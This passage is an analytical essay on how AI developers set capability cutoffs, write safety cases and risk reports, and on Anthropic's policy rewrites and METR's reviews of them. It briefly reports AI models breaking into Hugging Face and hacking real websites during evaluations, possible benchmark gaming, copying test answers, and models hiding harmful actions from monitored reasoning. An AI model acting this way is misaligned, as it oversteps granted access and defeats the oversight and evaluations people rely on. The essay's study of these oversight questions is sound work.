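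The protection disappears if one change affects every test. A weak harness, a small token budget or a model's tendency to refuse anything that looks like an evaluation can lower all ten scores at once. A company that builds its own composite can also choose the benchmarks, and nobody else can check the choice if the company keeps the benchmarks secret.

There is little direct evidence on gaming. Ho and colleagues looked for it by comparing nine benchmarks on which major developers had reported results with ten on which they had not, all from 2024 or later. If developers were tuning their models to the benchmarks they advertise, or reporting only flattering results, models should look more capable on the first set. They looked more capable by 0.12 units. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year of progress, though at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth. The difference was not statistically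 significant, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large (p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37).

This is weak evidence that tuning has not greatly inflated the index. Developers may still have tuned their models for the benchmarks, because a comparison of 19 benchmarks could miss a moderate effect and developers can tune for a benchmark without reporting the result. A gap of 0.12 units is about three points on the published index, enough to move a borderline model across a cutoff. Most importantly, the developers in this comparison wanted high scores and had no reason to score low to avoid safeguards, so it is still unknown whether a composite would hold up if crossing a cutoff required expensive safeguards.

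### What the testing profession recommends

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* says that a decision with a major impact on a student should consider "not just scores from a single test but other relevant information." Three American associations of researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME) produced the *Standards* jointly. The testing organisation ETS quotes this rule, Standard 12.10 of the 2014 edition, in its guidance on California's school tests, and describes the results of those tests as approximations of what students have mastered.

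*Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions* similarly points out that nobody would commit a patient to hospital against their will on the basis of one psychological test, without reviewing the case file and talking to the patient at length. Even a well-made test with a fair cutoff measures only part of what people mean by competence.

The rule does not ban cutoffs or say how to combine the evidence. It protects the person taking the test, whereas an AI company's tests are meant to protect everyone else. A pupil wrongly held back suffers the harm directly, so a school has good reason to look for evidence in the pupil's favour. If an AI company used "other relevant information" mainly to excuse a crossed threshold, the rule would work against the people at risk.

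The reasoning behind the rule still applies to AI, because one score measures only part of what a model can do. A company could follow it without weakening its safeguards by starting an investigation or adding temporary protections whenever any one score crosses its threshold, and by requiring several kinds of evidence before lifting those protections.

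## Replacing the cutoff with an overall judgement

A fixed rule can only combine evidence that somebody has turned into a score. Much of what a company knows about a model comes in other forms, such as engineers' experience with the model, a weakness in the company's security, or an incident during training. Some developers therefore write an argument that draws on all of this evidence, and a person decides whether the argument is good enough.

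### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

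Safety cases and cutoffs treat missing evidence differently. Under a cutoff, a model is cleared unless a test flags it. A developer making a safety case must show that the model is safe before it is cleared, so an inconclusive test is a reason for delay.

Suppose the invented company with the 100 laboratory questions has a model that scored 85, well above its cutoff of 60. Its safety case would claim that releasing the model won't make a biological attack significantly more likely. The company can't argue that the model lacks the knowledge, so it needs three supporting claims:

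1. Filters block almost all dangerous requests. The evidence is a month of attempts by hired experts to get past them.
2. Outsiders cannot steal the model and run it without the filters. The evidence is a security audit.
3. If somebody gets past the filters, the company's monitoring will catch it in time. The evidence is a series of surprise drills.

A reviewer then looks for gaps. The company may have forgotten that its own contractors use the model without filters, in which case it needs a fourth claim. Two claims may also depend on the same assumption. Suppose the filters and the monitoring each fail against a determined attacker 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 percent of the time. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker knows a trick that defeats both, both fail about 6 percent of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01).

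In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run may continue. Deciding early makes sense because a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. But the developer would have to make the safety case before the model is finished. Anthropic already has this problem when it reviews a model before letting its own staff use it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, that review is much shorter than a full assessment and consists mostly of discussions among key people. It relies mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model, saved during training.

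### What goes into a risk report

A risk report estimates how much danger a company's models pose and explains why the company is going ahead anyway. Unlike a safety case, it may conclude that the risk is high. Anthropic (2025) piloted the format in a report that an internal team and METR reviewed in unredacted form.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, lists what each report must contain. For each way a model might cause a catastrophe, Anthropic must describe the evidence about the model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. It must then assess the overall risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose where its practice has departed from what the previous report described.

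The reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, which a cutoff for public release would miss. They come out every three to six months, not with each new model. Their information can be up to 30 days old at publication, so it could be seven months old by the time the next report appears. To reduce this problem, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

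Anthropic's specialists draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

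This gives the final say to a chief executive who has a strong interest in going ahead. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic moved from fixed tests to overall judgement in two steps. In October 2024, it replaced tests named in advance with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Crossing a threshold still committed the company to stronger safeguards, grouped into "AI Safety Levels". Version 3.0 of its safety policy, in February 2026, loosened that commitment.

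In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its thresholds were ambiguous, American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and Anthropic worried that no company could meet the higher levels alone. It could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

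The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, study the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers.

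Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals. It reports its progress on these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them. One was to launch research projects on unusually strong security, which is much easier than achieving it.

The most controversial change concerned pausing. The earlier policy contained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 promises delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

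- Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

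Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a company faces the most pressure to continue. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic. GovAI, a research organisation, thinks it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It welcomes the extra transparency, though the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

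Anthropic's account supports the critics in one respect. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The firm commitment therefore seems to have worked where the company knew how to meet it. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve those safeguards, so it mainly gave up the promise about more capable models, which would have been the most burdensome to keep.

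### A survey of 16 staff

In its first report under the new policy, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded mainly from its survey of 16 employees that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

In its review, published in May, METR accepted this conclusion but not the evidence for it. METR considered the answer options a significant issue, because the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". It rated the sample of 16 as a minor issue.

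An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. More respondents would not have helped, since even a thousand such answers would be consistent with any probability up to 50 percent. Under the cost-of-error rule, action can be justified at a probability of only a few percent, and no answer on the form could show that the probability was lower than that. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

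Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

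Checking surprising answers is reasonable, but Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more risk. Nobody would have followed up with an employee who had misread the question and ticked the lowest box. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's title and wording may also have encouraged low answers, since one table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

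METR also doubted that staff can judge AI's effect on their work accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. If Anthropic's staff overrated AI in the same way, their survey answers would have overstated its abilities, which is an error on the side of caution. But the survey asked about future work with improved software, and people may underestimate what a new model can do with tools they haven't tried.

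A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument. METR pointed out that ruling out full automation of AI research does not rule out the danger, because AI could still speed up progress dramatically by doing all the engineering and running all the experiments while people choose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, though it thought this was probably true.

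The review shows that outside scrutiny is valuable, because nobody could have found the missing answer from the public report alone. METR learned of it from Anthropic and wrote a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the text. Its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 had also covered an original and a revised version, both of which METR (2026) published.

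METR's review came too late to affect Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6. METR began on March 6, about a month after the release, and delivered its final text on April 27. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover. METR also relied on Anthropic for the internal evidence, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

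### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next report, published on August 14, has a more explicit structure, which thezvi describes in detail. Its first part concerns misalignment, meaning that a model does something that its developers or any reasonable person would object to if they fully understood it. The report divides this into three kinds and estimates the risk from each as

risk = P × H × U,

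where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H the harm to expect if it does, and U the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. For example, a 2 percent probability and safeguards that stop 70 percent of the harm would give a risk of 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6 percent of H. Anthropic uses words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's assessment | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
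|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low (less confident) | Likely |

This structure lets a critic challenge a specific step. thezvi disputes the "somewhat likely" in the second row, because a company that has failed to notice a widespread fault probably hasn't guarded against it either. The report acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if models could do harmful things without revealing them in their written reasoning or their actions.

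thezvi also doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would notice a serious problem. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three of these cases involved hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records.

The report raises the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Neither rating has a strict definition, as thezvi notes, so readers cannot tell whether the estimated risk has doubled or grown tenfold. The policy also doesn't specify what to do when the rating changes.

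According to SiliconANGLE, the report says models have not doubled the pace of progress in AI research. But Anthropic is less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 is an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

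For this report, Anthropic also used a new test of whether models can find the root causes of problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85 percent. These scores are more informative than a box marked "<50%", but the 85 percent is itself a cutoff, and outsiders cannot run the test because it is built from Anthropic's internal problems.

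The report also contains information that no capability test would have revealed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from these chats for eleven months, and that Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. A requirement to describe safeguards and review past reports is useful because it can reveal such problems. The incident also shows that a confident overall judgement can be wrong about basic facts.

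### The case for fixed rules

Supporters of fixed rules point out that outsiders can check whether a company has followed a rule, as they could with xAI's limit on dishonesty. There is no comparable way to show that a chief executive was wrong to call a risk "low".

With a rule, the company also commits itself before it knows how hard the commitment will be to keep. Once a model is finished and customers are waiting, people can easily find reasons why crossing a threshold shouldn't count. This is why thezvi wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing is harmless. He accepts that they must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to set a strict one, but he wants them to need much stronger reasons for doing so, especially when a release is pending.

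Psychologists have also found that simple rules often predict better than experts. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as who would succeed in training. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

The formulas can be simple. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showed that giving every factor equal weight often works well. This method scores each factor by how many standard deviations it is above or below average, then adds the scores. An applicant who is 1.0 standard deviations above average on grades, 0.5 above on a test and 0.2 below on the quality of their college gets 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.2, or 1.3. In one of Dawes's examples, a university admissions committee's ratings correlated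 0.19 with teachers' later ratings of the students, while an equal-weight sum of three such factors correlated 0.48.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. They were clearly better in 63 studies, about as good in 65, and clearly worse in 8. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they also had information from interviews, which suggests that richer evidence doesn't always improve a judgement.

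However, these studies concern decisions that people make repeatedly and whose outcomes they eventually learn. A university sees how its students do and can correct its formula. AI companies have no record of catastrophes to show which scores lead to disaster, so they cannot know whether their rule is a good one. Experts who assess catastrophic risk lack this feedback too, so the objection weakens the case for rules but does not strengthen the case for judgement.

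Some of the findings may still apply. A formula always gives the same answer for the same evidence, while a person's answer may vary with the day or with who is asking. Equal weights also don't have to be fitted to past outcomes, although somebody must know which factors matter and in which direction. Dawes concluded that experts are better at choosing and rating the relevant information than at combining it. An AI company could apply this by having specialists rate each kind of evidence separately and fixing in advance how to combine the ratings. But the company can't get the cutoff for the combined rating from this research, because it still depends on how likely danger is and how bad each error would be.

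Meehl also described a case where people should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't take into account. An evaluator who finds that a model copied the answers to a test has a similarly good reason to disregard its score. But people who want a different result may see exceptions where there are none.

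### Cutoffs that trigger a review

Many organisations combine the two approaches by using a cutoff to trigger a fuller review, which then decides the matter. Anthropic did this in 2024 with its threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate on their own. Reaching the threshold would no longer automatically require stricter safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that the original level of capability did not justify them. The threshold became a "checkpoint" that would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards.

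METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, starts with cheap tests and has several tiers of thresholds, so a small company doesn't have to pay for a full assessment while its models are far from dangerous.

Regulators can use cutoffs in the same way to decide which companies must produce risk assessments, as the EU does with training compute. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. Anthropic added that a capability threshold might make sense later, because dangerous models may come to need less compute.

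How well a mixed design works depends on what the review is allowed to do. Suppose a cutoff flags 95 percent of dangerous models and 40 percent of harmless ones, while a full review flags 90 percent and 20 percent. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Design | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff alone | 95% | 40% |
| Review of every model, without a cutoff | 90% | 20% |
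| Review after a crossing, which can overturn it | 86% | 8% |
| Same, but commercial pressure makes reviewers lenient (they flag 60% and 10%) | 57% | 4% |
| Review of every model, which can add a flag but not remove one | 99.5% | 52% |

Suppose a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and there is one dangerous model and one safe one. The last design then has the lowest expected loss, at 0.6, compared with 1.4 for the cutoff alone and 3.0 for a review that can overturn crossings. If the two errors are equally bad, the review that can overturn crossings is best. Pressure on the reviewers does far more harm in that design, because lenient reviewers can overturn a correct warning.

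A company could compromise by adding safeguards as soon as a model crosses the threshold and letting only outside reviewers remove them. It would need to set a deadline for the review, because expecting to wait a year for a decision would give it a reason to keep its models from crossing.

The company should also not control whether the review happens. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic's leaders or the Trust decide whether the omissions are serious enough. The Trust can also request a review. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report, though METR later reviewed the section on automated research.

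Even this trigger has proved hard to apply. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes that progress dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Version 3.4 also requires outside review when a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's November declaration concerned the company's overall progress, so it is unclear whether the declaration triggers that review.

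A saturated test is also a poor trigger for review. If the cutoff in the example flagged 95 percent of harmless models, nearly every model would go to review, and the cutoff would save reviewers almost no work. Under the design in which reviewers cannot remove a flag, 96 percent of harmless models would get extra safeguards.
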